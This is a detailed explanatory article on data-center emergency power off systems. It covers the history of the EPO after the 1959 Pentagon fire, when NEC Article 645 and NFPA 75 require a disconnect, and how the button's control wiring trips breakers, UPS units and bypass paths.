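# Emergency power off systems in data centers: what the codes require, what the button cuts, and whether it could shut down an AI system

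## What an emergency power off system is and where it came from

An emergency power off (EPO) system lets one person cut the electricity to all or part of a computer room from a single control, usually a red button near a door. Pressing it shuts off the equipment before anyone sprays water on it or walks among it in smoke, and stops live circuits from feeding a fire. Most EPO systems are in data centers, the rooms and buildings where companies and governments keep their servers. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the two documents that set the rules for these systems in the United States. The National Electrical Code (NEC) covers wiring, and NFPA 75 is a standard for protecting information technology equipment from fire.

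An ordinary building has no need of such a button, because opening the main switch turns everything off. In a data center it doesn't.

### From the utility to the rack

The utility delivers power at high voltage, and a transformer lowers it to a level the building can use. The power then enters the switchgear, a row of steel cabinets holding large circuit breakers. At or near the switchgear, a transfer switch feeds the building from the utility normally and from backup generators, usually diesels, when the utility fails. The power then goes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps a bank of batteries charged and feeds the computers from them the moment the incoming supply drops out. From the UPS, power runs to the power distribution units (PDUs), cabinets that divide it into many smaller circuits. Those circuits end at the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Larger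 sites often build the whole chain twice and connect each server to both chains.

If a fire officer opens the main breaker where the utility supply enters the building, the computers keep running. The UPS loses its input, and the batteries take over without a gap long enough to disturb the servers. Sensors at the transfer switch detect the missing voltage and start the generators, which power the building within a minute or so. Opening the breaker causes the same loss of voltage as a grid failure, and the backup equipment is designed to keep the computers running through one. A main breaker placed after the generators would cut them off too, but the batteries would still carry the load for some minutes.

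The first reason Lamendola gives in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* for the NEC having a separate article on computer rooms is that these rooms keep their power after first responders shut off the main. The fire-safety writer Francis Brannigan raised the same concern in *Tech Hotels Update*. He warned fire chiefs about windowless buildings packed with servers and telephone switches, where a traditional attack would send crews "blundering around live electrical equipment in total darkness". If the crew cuts power to the building, Brannigan asked, "Will an automatic backup generator recharge lines thought to be dead?" In most data centers it will, because the generator is there to restore power when the building's supply is cut.

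An EPO system avoids the problem by opening breakers between the batteries and the racks, which cuts power to the racks whichever source is feeding the UPS.

### The button and the breaker

People use "the EPO" to refer to two things that the NEC names separately. The disconnecting means is the breaker, switch or contactor that physically separates the equipment from its power source. The button is a remote disconnect control, which operates the disconnecting means from a distance. The disconnecting means carries the full load current, often hundreds of amperes or more, while the button's circuit carries only a small control current.

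Remote buttons and hand-operated switches are easy to confuse. Lamendola describes the remote disconnect by the door, then advises the operator to stand to the right of the switch and pull it down with the left hand, out of the path of a possible blast. This is sensible for someone opening a large switch by hand under load. Someone pressing a button by the door faces a different risk, because any arc would form inside a breaker that may be in another room.

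A fault in the control wiring can disable the button while still letting someone open the breaker by hand. A different fault can trip the breaker without anyone pressing the button. Removing the button from the wall leaves the breaker in place.

The arrangement is nearly as old as the business computer. IBM's *RAMAC 305 Installation Manual* (1959) was a guide for customers preparing a room for an early machine with disk storage. IBM advised them to have a main breaker operated by a pushbutton near the operating console or next to the main exit door. If the breakers or fuses were outside the machine room, IBM required a way to operate them remotely from inside.

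IBM's mainframes also had an emergency control on the machine itself. Painter (2007), in *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)*, recalled that the operator had to pull it, that a mechanical latch then stopped anyone from pushing it back in, and that resetting it took both hands. The room button is a push control, and later sections describe cases in which people pushed it by accident.

### How a code becomes law

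NFPA cannot make law. According to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones* (2024), it was founded in November 1896 and grew out of meetings of insurance professionals who were unhappy with inconsistent sprinkler installations. It now has more than 10,000 volunteers on some 250 technical committees, who maintain over 300 codes and standards. The NEC first appeared in 1897, and NFPA took it over in 1911.

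These committees write model codes, which have no legal force until a state, county or city adopts a particular edition, often with amendments. NFPA says all 50 states have adopted the NEC, though not necessarily the same edition. When NFPA was about to relax the rule on where the EPO button must go, TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) warned that local adoption could take another one to three years. The old rule stayed in force where it was already law until the new edition was adopted there.

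NFPA 75 applies less uniformly. UL Solutions' *NFPA 75-2024* (2024) explains that some jurisdictions adopt it and that insurers use it when they approve computer rooms. When the 2013 edition was current, Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Applying NFPA 75 in data centers* noted that not every jurisdiction had adopted it. So an owner may follow the standard because the local fire code or an insurer requires it. The standard also keeps changing. Members of the public can propose revisions, and the proposals that NFPA (2026) compiled for the next edition filled 139 pages.

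The codes use the term authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) for the person or office that decides whether a room complies. The AHJ is often a fire marshal or an electrical inspector, and a building may have to satisfy more than one. AHJs have discretion. For instance, draft text that NFPA (2023) prepared for NFPA 75 lets a licensed designer meet the standard's goals by an alternative route if the AHJ finds the design documents acceptable. Two identical server rooms in neighboring states can therefore lawfully differ in whether they have an emergency power off button. The NEC itself requires a disconnect only under certain conditions, which are narrower than the button's fame suggests.

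### The Pentagon fire

Nearly every history of the EPO starts with a fire on July 2, 1959, in a Pentagon basement computer room run by an Air Force statistical agency. The fullest account is Arlington Fire Journal's *Pentagon Fire* (2005). The room had no sprinklers, and it held stacks of magnetic tape, which burned for more than five hours. A neighboring federal fire department received the first alarm at 10:45 a.m., but the county fire department did not get a call until 11:16. Crews had breathing apparatus that lasted thirty minutes, and they needed about twenty to reach the fire and get out again, which left about ten to fight it. They put it out only after breaking through the concourse floor above with jackhammers to release the heat. Of the roughly 300 firefighters involved, more than 30 went to hospital. The press reported no deaths, but in 2015 a reader wrote to the Journal that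 their grandfather, Horace Woodward, had helped people out of the building that day, gone home and died of smoke inhalation.

The cause of the fire is less clear. Reporters at the time passed on speculation about defective wiring. Decades later, Brannigan blamed a lightbulb that set fire to combustible ceiling tiles during building work. King's slide course for engineers, *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure*, also blames a lightbulb, but places it next to a stack of tape. There is much less dispute that tape kept the fire going. An Air Force officer told reporters that the lost reels were acetate, which ignited more easily than polyester, the other common kind. A year later, *The Combustibility of Magnetic Tape* (1960), by the tape maker 3M, gave an ignition temperature in contact with flame of about 500°F for acetate and 700°F for polyester.

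None of these accounts describes live computers feeding the fire or hurting the crews. A power cutoff switch might have helped if the wiring was at fault, and it would have given firefighters one less thing to worry about, but it would not have put out burning tape. The more obvious lessons were to install sprinklers and use metal cabinets.

The size of the loss is also disputed. Donelan (2007), in *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)*, quotes a trade article that put it at $6.9 million and three IBM mainframes. The more widely repeated figure, $30 million, appears in N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Secrets Lost in Big Fire*, a dispatch sent from Washington the day after the fire, when crews were still clearing smoking debris and the board of inquiry had barely begun. Later articles that repeat it, including TechTarget's, take it from the Arlington Fire Journal, so they add no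 independent support. The Journal gives $30 million in its own narrative but further down gives "more than $7 million", which it attributes to NFPA.

The lower figure, $6.9 million, is probably more accurate because it is close to NFPA's loss estimate, which deserves more trust than a number from the first day's reporting. The two figures may also measure different things, with the larger one including more of the building or the lost data. An NFPA report from 1959 would settle the matter, but the Journal gives NFPA's figure only secondhand. The number of computers is also uncertain. There were three mainframes according to Donelan's source, but 3M, writing within a year of the fire, counted two.

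### Machines or lives

NFPA tentatively adopted what became NFPA 75 at its 1961 annual meeting and made it official in 1962, mainly because of the Pentagon fire, according to *Updates, changes to NFPA 75 affect data centers*, a Consulting-Specifying Engineer article by Mark Aaby of the committee responsible for the standard. The federal government had its own recommended practice by March 1962, which *Standard Practice for the Fire Protection of Essential Electronic Equipment Operations* (Balog, Boyes and colleagues, 1978) later revised. Richard Schlosser, a data center designer who spent a week in a library tracing the EPO rule through old codes, told TechTarget that Congress had asked NFPA to write rules after the fire, and that the new rules included a kill switch at the computer console. Schlosser is the only source here for the claim about Congress.

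Sean Donelan, who has designed data centers without EPO buttons, gives a different account. According to Donelan, IBM originally recommended the switch to NFPA to protect property, not as a life-safety measure, and people later forgot the reason. Donelan (2021), in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, adds that a mainframe used to cost more than the building around it and that insurers did not want it damaged in a fire.

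IBM's manuals support part of this. The company was recommending a pushbutton by the exit in 1959, at least two years before NFPA had a standard. Whether it was doing so before the Pentagon fire that July is less clear, because the RAMAC manual is dated only by year. The manual states that it replaces an earlier version and changes only the cover format and the order of the illustrations, so the advice is older than the surviving text. This makes a date before the fire more likely but doesn't prove it. The manuals went to customers, so they aren't evidence that IBM lobbied NFPA, and Donelan is the only source for that claim.

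The manuals support Donelan's account of the motive less clearly. IBM called the remote shutoff "a safety precaution", and IBM (1964) repeated the pushbutton advice to buyers of its 7090 mainframes in a chapter that calls safety "a vital factor". RCA (1967), from a rival manufacturer, recommended a remote power-off device in almost the same terms. In the RAMAC manual, though, safety meant protecting equipment as well as people. IBM wrote there that shatterproof windows would improve the safety of "personnel and equipment". The manual's list of emergency measures for staff training begins with shutting off the power and puts evacuating records ahead of evacuating personnel. The order may mean nothing, but it suggests that IBM didn't think of the chapter as mainly about protecting lives.

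NFPA 75 states its purpose more plainly, which is to protect equipment, and the areas that house it, from damage by fire, smoke, corrosion, heat and water. That favors Donelan's reading of the early years. The NEC aims to protect people as well as property, and by the time the industry tried to loosen the EPO rule, firefighters were the rule's strongest defenders. Schlosser told TechTarget that they regarded the button as a life-saving device and that giving it up was "a big deal" for them. Both accounts of the button's purpose can therefore be right for different decades. Computer makers recommended it as a precaution for expensive machines, and fire crews later came to count on it for their own safety.

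Donelan offers one more motive, which has influenced the present code more than any other. IBM wanted to wire its machine rooms in ways that the ordinary electrical rules did not allow. According to Donelan, the big red button was part of a bargain that allowed these special wiring methods only in rooms that had one.

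## When the codes require a disconnect

The NEC still contains the trade-off that Donelan described. Article 645, which covers information technology equipment, lets an owner wire a computer room more cheaply and less strictly than the general rules allow if the room meets six conditions. One of them is a disconnect that cuts power to the equipment. An owner who doesn't need the special wiring can follow the general rules instead, and Article 645 then does not require an emergency power off button.

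NFPA 75 contains almost the same disconnect rule, but it doesn't offer relaxed wiring rules in exchange, as Article 645 does. Where a state or city has adopted NFPA 75 into law, a room can need a disconnect even if its owner doesn't use Article 645's relaxed rules. Neither document requires a button that shuts down a whole building.

### What the owner gets

Many computer rooms have a raised floor, a platform of removable panels with a gap beneath it. Cables run through the gap, and often the cooling system blows cold air through it toward the racks. That air would carry smoke from a cable fire into the room. The NEC's general wiring rules, in Chapter 3, therefore require power wiring in any space that carries air to run in metal conduit, metal-clad cable or one of a few other types suited to air spaces.

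Article 645 relaxes this. The revisions for the 2026 edition (NFPA, 2024) let an installer run the power cords of listed computer equipment under the floor. ("Listed" means a recognized testing laboratory has evaluated the product and put it on a published list.) Staff can plug a server into an outlet beneath the floor panels and move it later without calling an electrician to reroute conduit. NFPA 75 has a similar allowance and limits these cords to 15 feet.

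The article also allows more types of data cable. Plenum cable has the strictest limits on flame and smoke, riser cable is for vertical shafts, and general-purpose cable has to pass easier tests than either. Installers may use all three grades under the floor if an automatic fire suppression system protects that space. Otherwise, they may use only plenum cable and DP, a type made for computer-room floors. Optical fiber follows the same pattern, except that it has no DP type.

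The general rules also require installers to secure cables, boxes and conduit in place. Article 645 waives this requirement under a raised floor for cables and connectors listed for IT equipment. NFPA 75 used to waive it everywhere, but its committee deleted that clause because it conflicted with the NEC. The committee noted that the NEC's waiver covers only rooms that meet all of Article 645's conditions (NFPA, 2018).

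These allowances save conduit and labor, as well as time whenever racks move. They help much less if an operator puts the racks on a solid floor and runs the cables overhead in open trays.

### The six conditions

The 2026 NEC lists the conditions in section 645.5. The room must meet all of them:

1. It has a disconnect that complies with section 645.10.
2. It has its own heating, ventilating and air-conditioning (HVAC) system, separate from the rest of the building. A shared system also qualifies if it has fire and smoke dampers where the ducts enter the room, and if smoke detectors, the disconnect or both can close them.
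3. All the IT and communications equipment in it is listed, including any measuring or laboratory equipment.
4. Only the people who maintain and operate the equipment occupy the room or have access to it.
5. Fire-rated walls, floors and ceilings, with protected openings, separate it from other parts of the building.
6. It contains only the electrical equipment and wiring that its operation needs. Telephones, fire alarms, security systems and leak detectors count as part of that.

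Together, the conditions seem designed to limit the harm if loose cable catches fire. The walls and dampers keep the fire in the room, the access rule means the people inside know the equipment, and the disconnect cuts the power.

A room that fails any one condition cannot use Article 645. A server room that doubles as an office fails the access condition, and a room with ordinary partition walls fails the fire-rating condition. The installer then has to follow the general rules, which contain no equivalent of section 645.10. The NEC can therefore require a disconnect in a well-built computer room but not in a flimsier one next door. This makes sense because Article 645 trades looser wiring rules for a disconnect, while the flimsier room has to keep its wiring in conduit.

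Article 645 is optional even for a data center that meets all six conditions. NFPA said so in explanatory text for NFPA 75, where it called the article "permissive." A data center that opts out must follow the general rules for power, signal and fiber wiring. Chapters 1, 2 and 4 of the NEC apply either way. They require the breakers and switches that any building needs, but they don't require a control that cuts off every computer in a room.

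If an owner removes the disconnect from a room with cords and loose cables under the floor, the room no longer meets the conditions for that wiring. The owner would have to restore the disconnect or rewire the room.

### What the disconnect has to do

Section 645.10 of the NEC and section 11.4.5 of NFPA 75 have nearly the same text, so one table can cover both. The NFPA 75 clause numbers come from the current chapter on utilities, which NFPA (2026) reprinted among the proposals for the next edition.

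| NFPA 75 clause | NEC section | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4.5.1 | 645.10 | The owner provides an approved means of cutting power to all electronic equipment in the room, or in designated zones of it. |
| 11.4.5.2 | 645.10 | A similar means cuts power to all HVAC systems dedicated to the room or zone. |
| 11.4.5.3 | 645.10 | Operating the HVAC disconnect closes all required fire and smoke dampers. |
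| 11.4.5.4 | 645.10 | The owner uses remote controls or the alternative for sites without them. |
| 11.4.5.4.1.1 | 645.10(A) | Remote controls are in approved locations that authorized staff and emergency responders can readily reach in a fire. |
| 11.4.5.4.1.2 | 645.10(A) | The controls for equipment and for HVAC are next to each other and labeled. |
| 11.4.5.4.1.3 | 645.10(A) | One control may operate both. |
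| 11.4.5.4.1.4 | 645.10(A) | Each zone has an approved means of confining fire and smoke. |
| 11.4.5.4.1.5 | 645.10(A) | The owner may add protection against unintentional operation. |
| 11.4.5.4.2 | 645.10(B) | Some sites with qualified staff always available may omit the remote controls. |
| 11.4.5.5 | 645.10, exception | Certain industrial systems may follow NEC Article 685 instead. |

The word "approved" appears throughout the text and means acceptable to the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ). An inspector therefore has to accept the means of disconnection, the control's location and the way each zone contains a fire. The text doesn't specify a red button, a mushroom-shaped head or a place beside the exit door. A fire marshal may still insist on putting the control there, since that is where crews expect to find it.

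The disconnect must cut power to the electronic equipment. It doesn't have to cut the lighting, and NFPA 75 separately requires emergency lighting. It must also stop any HVAC system dedicated to the room, because running fans would feed air to the fire and spread smoke. If the room shares an HVAC system with the rest of the building, closing the dampers isolates the room while the shared fans keep running.

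The HVAC clause applies less clearly to liquid cooling, which pipes fluid to the racks or to the chips themselves. NFPA 75 covers coolant systems in a different section from HVAC, and section 11.4.5 mentions only HVAC. An owner could therefore argue that the coolant pumps may keep running after someone presses the button, though an AHJ could disagree.

An owner can divide a room into zones to limit how much of it one control turns off, but each zone must have an approved means of confining a fire. To split a large hall into four zones, for example, an operator has to satisfy the AHJ that a fire in one will stay there. This requirement protects firefighters, who could otherwise cut the power where the fire started while the fire spread to live equipment a few racks away.

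Remote controls are the standard route, but a site that qualifies to omit them still needs an approved way of cutting the power.

### Batteries and the UPS

Section 645.11 of the NEC, repeated in section 11.5.1 of NFPA 75, applies the disconnect rule to a UPS inside the computer room and to the circuits into and out of it. The disconnect must also separate the battery from its load. Without these requirements, the UPS could keep powering the racks after the incoming supply was disconnected.

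The first of two exceptions is for installations that comply with Article 685, which covers integrated industrial systems that operators need to shut down in an orderly sequence because an abrupt stop could injure people or damage equipment. An ordinary data center would struggle to qualify, because a sudden loss of power interrupts its work without creating that kind of physical danger.

Power sources of 750 volt-amperes or less are also exempt, whether they are UPS units or batteries inside the equipment. For modern servers a volt-ampere is roughly a watt, so the limit is about the output of a small office backup unit. A firefighter could still encounter live parts inside such a device, but it could not keep a whole rack live. Batteries that can do that are far too big for the exception, since a rack drawing 30 kilowatts needs forty times the limit.

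Section 645.11 covers only a UPS "within" the computer room, and large sites usually put theirs in a separate electrical room. The disconnect must still cut power to the racks, so a breaker has to open between the UPS and the equipment. The UPS and its batteries can stay energized in their own room, and the site still complies fully.

### NFPA 75 applies the rule without the bargain

Section 11.4.5 of NFPA 75 requires a disconnect whether or not the room has a raised floor, uses underfloor cords or meets the six conditions. The same chapter requires all electrical work to conform to the NEC, but according to the explanatory note to that requirement, owners may opt out of Article 645. Opting out changes which wiring rules apply to the room, but section 11.4.5 still applies.

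A city that adopts the NEC does not automatically adopt NFPA 75. Article 645 mentions NFPA 75 in several places, but only in informational notes, which inspectors can't enforce. So the disconnect rule doesn't apply to a room with ordinary wiring if the city has adopted only the NEC, but it may apply if the city has also adopted NFPA 75.

If the disconnect needs electrical power to operate, NFPA 75 also requires the fire alarm panel to monitor that power, so that staff learn of a failure before they need the button. According to the standard's explanatory material, a fire in a staffed room normally takes some time to set off the sprinklers, and operators are expected to use that time to shut down the power and limit damage to the equipment. This fits Donelan's view that the early rule was meant to protect property.

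Whether NFPA 75 applies depends on a documented risk assessment. Under the standard's application section, the "mere presence" of IT equipment does not trigger it. The assessment must cover factors including the danger to occupants and emergency responders, the size and value of the installation, local firefighting capability, the cost of an interruption and any backup site. Some of these favor a disconnect and others count against one. Both kinds could well apply to the same room, for example one that houses a hospital system that must never stop and that firefighters may have to enter blind.

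An owner can therefore conclude that a small server room doesn't need to follow NFPA 75. Where the standard is law, that conclusion needs approval from the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ).

NFPA 75 lets a risk assessment settle construction, fire suppression, detection and utility requirements only "where specifically permitted by this standard". Several clauses on sprinklers and suppression contain that permission, but the disconnect requirement in Section 11.4.5 doesn't. On a strict reading, an assessment can exempt a room from NFPA 75 altogether but can't remove the disconnect requirement from a room the standard covers. The remaining ways to avoid a disconnect are the alternative for staffed sites, Article 685, and a performance-based design that the AHJ accepts.

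Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire protection contractor, told the committee that very few data center designs begin with a detailed version of the assessment NFPA 75 calls for. Kaiser had never worked on a data center project where anybody discussed it. This is one contractor's experience, and an owner may do the assessment long before a contractor arrives. But if Kaiser's projects are typical, the choice to apply NFPA 75 usually comes from a local code, an insurer or habit, and the assessment has little influence.

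### Why there is no building-wide requirement

Both texts define the disconnect's reach as the computer room or designated zones within it, and neither requires a disconnect for a whole building or campus. A site with twelve data halls can comply with twelve separate disconnects, each affecting only its own hall, or with more if it divides the halls into zones.

Article 645 and NFPA 75 do not require one master control for a whole site. The belief that they do is understandable, because in a company with one computer room, the button by the door stopped every server in the building. Under the same rule, a modern site with many halls has many buttons, each with a limited effect. An owner may connect them all to one master control, and a local authority may have its own reasons for wanting one.

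NFPA 75 also requires the owner of a computer area with continuous power to post signs at its entrances warning that equipment stays energized after the main electrical service is off or the fire suppression system has operated. The committee evidently expects firefighters to encounter rooms where equipment is still live, and the rule would make little sense if the standard assumed a building-wide cutoff.

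### Three rooms

Suppose a company builds three 1,500-square-foot computer rooms, each with 20 racks drawing 10 kilowatts apiece. Each room has a UPS next door, fire-rated walls and its own cooling.

In Ohio, for example, the company installs a raised floor, plugs the racks into outlets beneath it and lays general-purpose data cable loose in the gap, under a suppression system. The city has adopted the NEC but not NFPA 75. Because this wiring relies on Article 645, the company must meet all six of the article's conditions, including the disconnect. Someone must be able to cut power to the 20 racks and the cooling units from an approved location, and the dampers must close.

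The company wires its next room, in the same city, under the general rules, with power in conduit overhead and data cables in trays. Because it uses none of the allowances in Article 645, it can leave out the button, even though the racks are identical and a fire in one of them would be just as dangerous to the crew.

The company then builds an exact copy of the overhead-wired room in a city where NFPA 75 is law. If the risk assessment leads the company or the AHJ to apply the standard, section 11.4.5 requires a disconnect for the equipment and the cooling. If the assessment finds that the room doesn't need the standard, and the AHJ agrees, the company can leave the button out here too.

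Whether a data center must have an EPO therefore depends on how the owner wired the room, which codes the locality has adopted and, where NFPA 75 is among them, the result of the risk assessment. Under the present rules, the size of the site and the kind of computing it does don't determine the answer.

### The 2026 NEC and modular data centers

Older guides place the six conditions in section 645.4. The 2026 edition puts them in 645.5, so an engineer who looks up the old number could easily think they were removed. During the revision, 645.4 became a list of cross-references to other articles. NFPA recorded that the responsible panel then deleted the list as redundant, because the code's general structure already makes those articles apply.

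The move did not change the substance of the conditions. The panel's only stated reason for the final changes to 645.5 was to correct section references. States adopt new editions at different times, so the old and new section numbers will both be in use for years. The current NFPA 75 cites section 645.5(D) for underfloor cables, but the 2026 NEC has those rules in 645.6(E).

The NEC's definition of a remote disconnect control used to have a tag limiting it to Article 645. The panel removed the tag because it expects other parts of the code to use the term.

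In 2014, NFPA added Article 646 for modular data centers, which are factory-built units, often resembling shipping containers, that arrive with racks, power distribution and cooling already inside. NFPA's guidance is to check first whether a data center is modular and to turn to Article 645 only if it isn't. The original Article 646 required a disconnect for the unit's electronic equipment in accordance with 645.10, plus one for its dedicated cooling. This requirement didn't depend on whether the unit used the relaxed wiring rules, so a modular unit could need a disconnect when an ordinary room beside it did not.

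The 2026 revision rearranged this article too. The panel deleted section 646.4, which had collected requirements from other articles, but moved three of its provisions to a new section, 646.24, because they were themselves installation requirements. The panel's statement identifies the three only by number, so the owner of a modular center would need to check 646.24 to see whether the disconnect rule is among them.

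NFPA 75 covers modular data centers if someone decides to apply it based on the risk assessment. A chapter the committee drafted for them in 2018 allows their construction, location, and fire protection and detection equipment to be based on that assessment. The list does not include the electrical disconnect.

### Proposals for the next NFPA 75

The next edition of NFPA 75 is due in 2028, and one proposal would greatly widen its reach. Kaiser wants to replace the risk test with fixed thresholds. The standard would apply to any computer room or area that meets one of three criteria:

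- a combined area of more than 1,000 square feet
- total IT power consumption of 500 kilowatts or more
- a single rack that consumes 30 kilowatts or more.

Kaiser argues that optional use based on an assessment, which is "often poorly executed", is out of date now that the public depends so heavily on computing. A related proposal by Kaiser also puts the equipment in an AI data center at more than $8 million per rack. ORR would presumably gain work from a broader standard, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

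The thresholds are low. All three example rooms exceed 1,000 square feet, so the standard would apply to the one in the NFPA 75 city without debate about risk. The 500-kilowatt test would cover smaller rooms with fairly dense equipment, such as 25 racks at 20 kilowatts each. The rack test matters most for AI computing. Kaiser gives 50 to 100 kilowatts per rack as typical for one common form of liquid cooling and 100 to 300 for another, so a single such rack would bring its room under the standard.

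Section 11.4.5 would then apply to nearly every AI data center in places that have adopted NFPA 75, and nothing would change elsewhere. The disconnect would still work room by room. Kaiser would no longer let owners use a risk assessment to decide whether the standard applies, but would let them use an approved, detailed one to justify departing from a particular requirement.

Charles Macaulay of Microsoft's data center operations proposed extending the UPS rule to a UPS that supports the computer room from a separate space, which would close the gap described above. Macaulay also proposed requiring the disconnect to separate the UPS from its load, instead of the battery from its load as the current text requires. The new wording would ensure that the racks lose power, but the battery could stay connected to the electronics inside the UPS cabinet. That is probably enough for someone fighting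 a fire in the racks, but the current wording is safer for someone fighting a fire in the UPS.

Kelly Nicolello of UL Solutions proposed deleting clause 11.4.5.3, on closing the dampers, as a duplicate of clause 11.4.5.1.4, which does not exist in the chapter as NFPA reprinted it. But section 11.1.3 does require dampers to operate when someone uses the disconnect, so the deletion would probably change little. Nicolello also resubmitted the whole chapter containing section 11.4.5. The only reason given was that its title, "Utilities", might mislead readers, so the resubmission is not evidence of a plan to rewrite the disconnect rule.

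The committee's first-draft meeting was scheduled for April 28, 2026, according to HFM Magazine's *Codes & Standards*. The notice gives the agenda but no decisions. The thresholds are best treated as one contractor's proposal unless a published draft includes them. Even then, a first draft goes out for public comment before the committee prepares a second.

### Outside the United States

NFPA's texts have force abroad only where a government adopts them or a contract or insurer requires them. Mexico's national wiring standard, NOM-001-SEDE, follows the structure of the NEC and has its own Article 645, so it offers a similar trade of looser wiring rules for a disconnect. The United Kingdom's wiring standard, BS 7671, instead calls for emergency switching in any part of an installation where someone may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger. That test applies equally to workshops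 and server halls, regardless of how the owner ran the cables under the floor. The designer has to judge from the room's hazards whether it needs a button.

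## How a press of the button cuts the power

Pressing an EPO button opens or closes a small pair of electrical contacts. A low-voltage control loop carries that change to a relay panel, which sends a separate command to each breaker, contactor and UPS that has to act. The racks lose power only if every device that could still feed them opens.

### From the contact to the relay panel

The control loop usually runs at 24 volts of direct current, with so little power available that a damaged wire is unlikely to shock anyone or start a fire. Under the NEC this is Class 2 wiring. Long thin wires lose voltage, so manufacturers limit the distance between the button and the UPS. The limit is 150 meters in Eaton's *Power Xpert 9395C UPS Installation and Operation Manual*, which covers a UPS of about one megawatt.

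A relay is a switch operated by a small current, and a panel of relays turns one signal into many. Each output has its own contacts, which keep its circuits separate from the others because a UPS input and a breaker coil work at very different power levels. Schneider Electric's *Galaxy VS* (2025), a manual for UPS units of 10 to 150 kilowatts, warns installers to connect only confirmed Class 2 circuits to the EPO terminals. The coil in a nearby breaker may draw ten amperes or more.

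A small site can do without the panel. Eaton's *Powerware 9395 UPS (1000–1100 kVA) Installation and Operation Manual* describes a button with two contact blocks, one to signal the UPS and the other to trip the breakers that feed it. Satchell (2021), in *Never push the Big Red Button*, recalled data centers with an even simpler arrangement, where the button opened one contactor in a breaker panel and cut power to every circuit in that panel at once.

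Manufacturers also use "EPO" for the shutdown of a single machine, as in Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015). The EPO terminals on a UPS control only that UPS, while a room's EPO may have to control several UPS units and dozens of breakers.

### Shunt trips, undervoltage releases and contactors

A shunt trip is a coil inside a breaker. When the control circuit applies voltage to the coil, it releases the breaker's latch, letting springs open the contacts. An undervoltage release holds the latch while voltage is applied and opens the breaker when the voltage disappears. A contactor is a heavy-duty relay whose contacts carry the load current. In the usual type, a coil holds the contacts together and a spring separates them when the coil loses power.

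These devices behave differently when the control supply fails. A breaker with a shunt trip stays closed and the button stops working, possibly without anyone noticing. A breaker with an undervoltage release opens at once, even if there is no emergency. A contactor also opens, but it can close again by itself when the supply returns, whereas someone normally has to reset a tripped breaker.

Battery breakers use both approaches. Vertiv's *Liebert EXL S1 Operation and Maintenance Guide*, for UPS units of 250 to 1,200 kVA, specifies an undervoltage release on the battery disconnect so that any shutdown or failure removes the battery's voltage from the UPS. Schneider Electric's Galaxy VS accepts either type of coil. At 24 volts, the UPS can supply the coil with up to 1.6 amperes continuously, 10 amperes for 1.3 seconds, 20 amperes for 200 milliseconds or 30 amperes for 60 milliseconds. A breaker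 whose coil draws 30 amperes therefore has to trip within 60 milliseconds, so the installer has to match the coil to the UPS.

A battery breaker also has to interrupt direct current, which is harder than interrupting alternating current. Alternating current at 60 hertz drops to zero 120 times a second, which helps to extinguish the arc between separating contacts. Direct current doesn't drop to zero in this way, so the breaker must stretch and cool the arc until it goes out. The same difficulty may soon extend beyond batteries. In a proposal for the next NFPA 75, Kelly Nicolello of UL Solutions asked for immediate attention to the trend toward distributing power through data centers at 800 volts of direct current. An EPO in such a building would need breakers or contactors rated for that voltage all the way to the racks.

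### Why turning off the inverter isn't enough

In a typical large UPS, a rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, which charges the battery and feeds an inverter. The inverter turns it back into alternating current for the racks. If the inverter fails or overloads, a fast electronic switch called a static bypass can keep the racks running by connecting them straight to the incoming supply.

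The bypass also takes over when an operator turns the inverter off by hand, and on Vertiv's units the racks normally switch to it without interruption. A command that only stopped the inverter would therefore leave the racks running on utility power. In the energy-saving ECO mode, the bypass already feeds the racks whenever the utility supply is good enough, so stopping the inverter would not change their power source.

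An EPO signal has to stop the inverter, block the bypass and open the battery breaker together. According to Thomas & Betts' *Using the Remote Emergency Power-off switch*, one press opens the input, output and bypass contactors of a 225 to 275 kVA UPS, trips the battery breaker and turns off the power module, with no confirmation step. Schneider Electric's *What is EPO in Smart-UPS SRT?* describes a smaller unit that shuts off without switching to its battery. In both cases someone must restart the UPS by hand.

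On other units, the effect of an EPO signal depends more on how the installer sets them up. On the Galaxy VS, the signal turns off the inverter by default, but Schneider Electric can change the setting so that it forces the unit into static bypass instead, which takes the battery and inverter out of the path while the utility keeps feeding the racks. That setting could suit a problem inside the UPS, but for a fire among the racks the site would need another breaker to cut the supply.

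Eaton's *Powerware 9355 UPS (10/15 kVA) User's Guide* gives a similar warning about a much smaller UPS. On an EPO signal, the unit shuts down its converters, releases its relays and trips the battery breaker, but Eaton says the site must also disconnect the input power to ensure that the UPS stops feeding the load in every operating mode. Liebert's *Remote Emergency Power Off* describes the usual solution on another UPS. The signal opens all the unit's own breakers, and the same circuit typically opens the external breakers that supply the bypass and the controls.

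Cutting only the UPS's input doesn't cut power to the equipment either, because the battery takes over. Nova Electric's *Emergency Power Off (EPO) Option for Galaxy Series UPS Systems* describes a solution in which the room's EPO signal trips a battery breaker at the same time.

### Paths around the UPS

Many sites have a maintenance bypass, a set of breakers outside the UPS that lets technicians work on it while the racks stay on. When the bypass is closed and the UPS is isolated, power reaches the racks without passing through the UPS, so an EPO signal to the UPS doesn't cut it. The room's EPO must also trip the maintenance-bypass breaker or a breaker closer to the racks. If the installer overlooks this, the button won't shut off the racks while the bypass is in use, which is when people are working on the power system.

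If the EPO opens a breaker in the wrong place, the generator can restore power to the racks. Suppose the button trips only the utility main and the battery breaker. The racks lose power, but the generator then starts as it would in a grid failure and restores the supply. Schneider Electric warns that a UPS with autostart enabled restarts by itself when the supply returns. The racks could then come back on while firefighters were standing among them. Opening a breaker between the transfer switch and the UPS avoids this because it blocks both the utility and the generator. Sites can also wire the EPO to stop the generator, but this affects everything else the generator feeds.

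At a site with duplicate power chains, the EPO must open both, or the servers keep running.

If someone activates the EPO on just one of several UPS units sharing a load in parallel, the load can lose power only briefly. Schneider Electric's *Power Break during EPO operation in the parallel system of Easy 3S* explains that the other units then transfer the load to their bypasses, and the event log records "Load disconnected" and "Load on bypass" together. The interruption may crash the servers, but the room still has power afterward. To stop all the units at once, Schneider tells sites to use a single remote signal wired in series through every unit.

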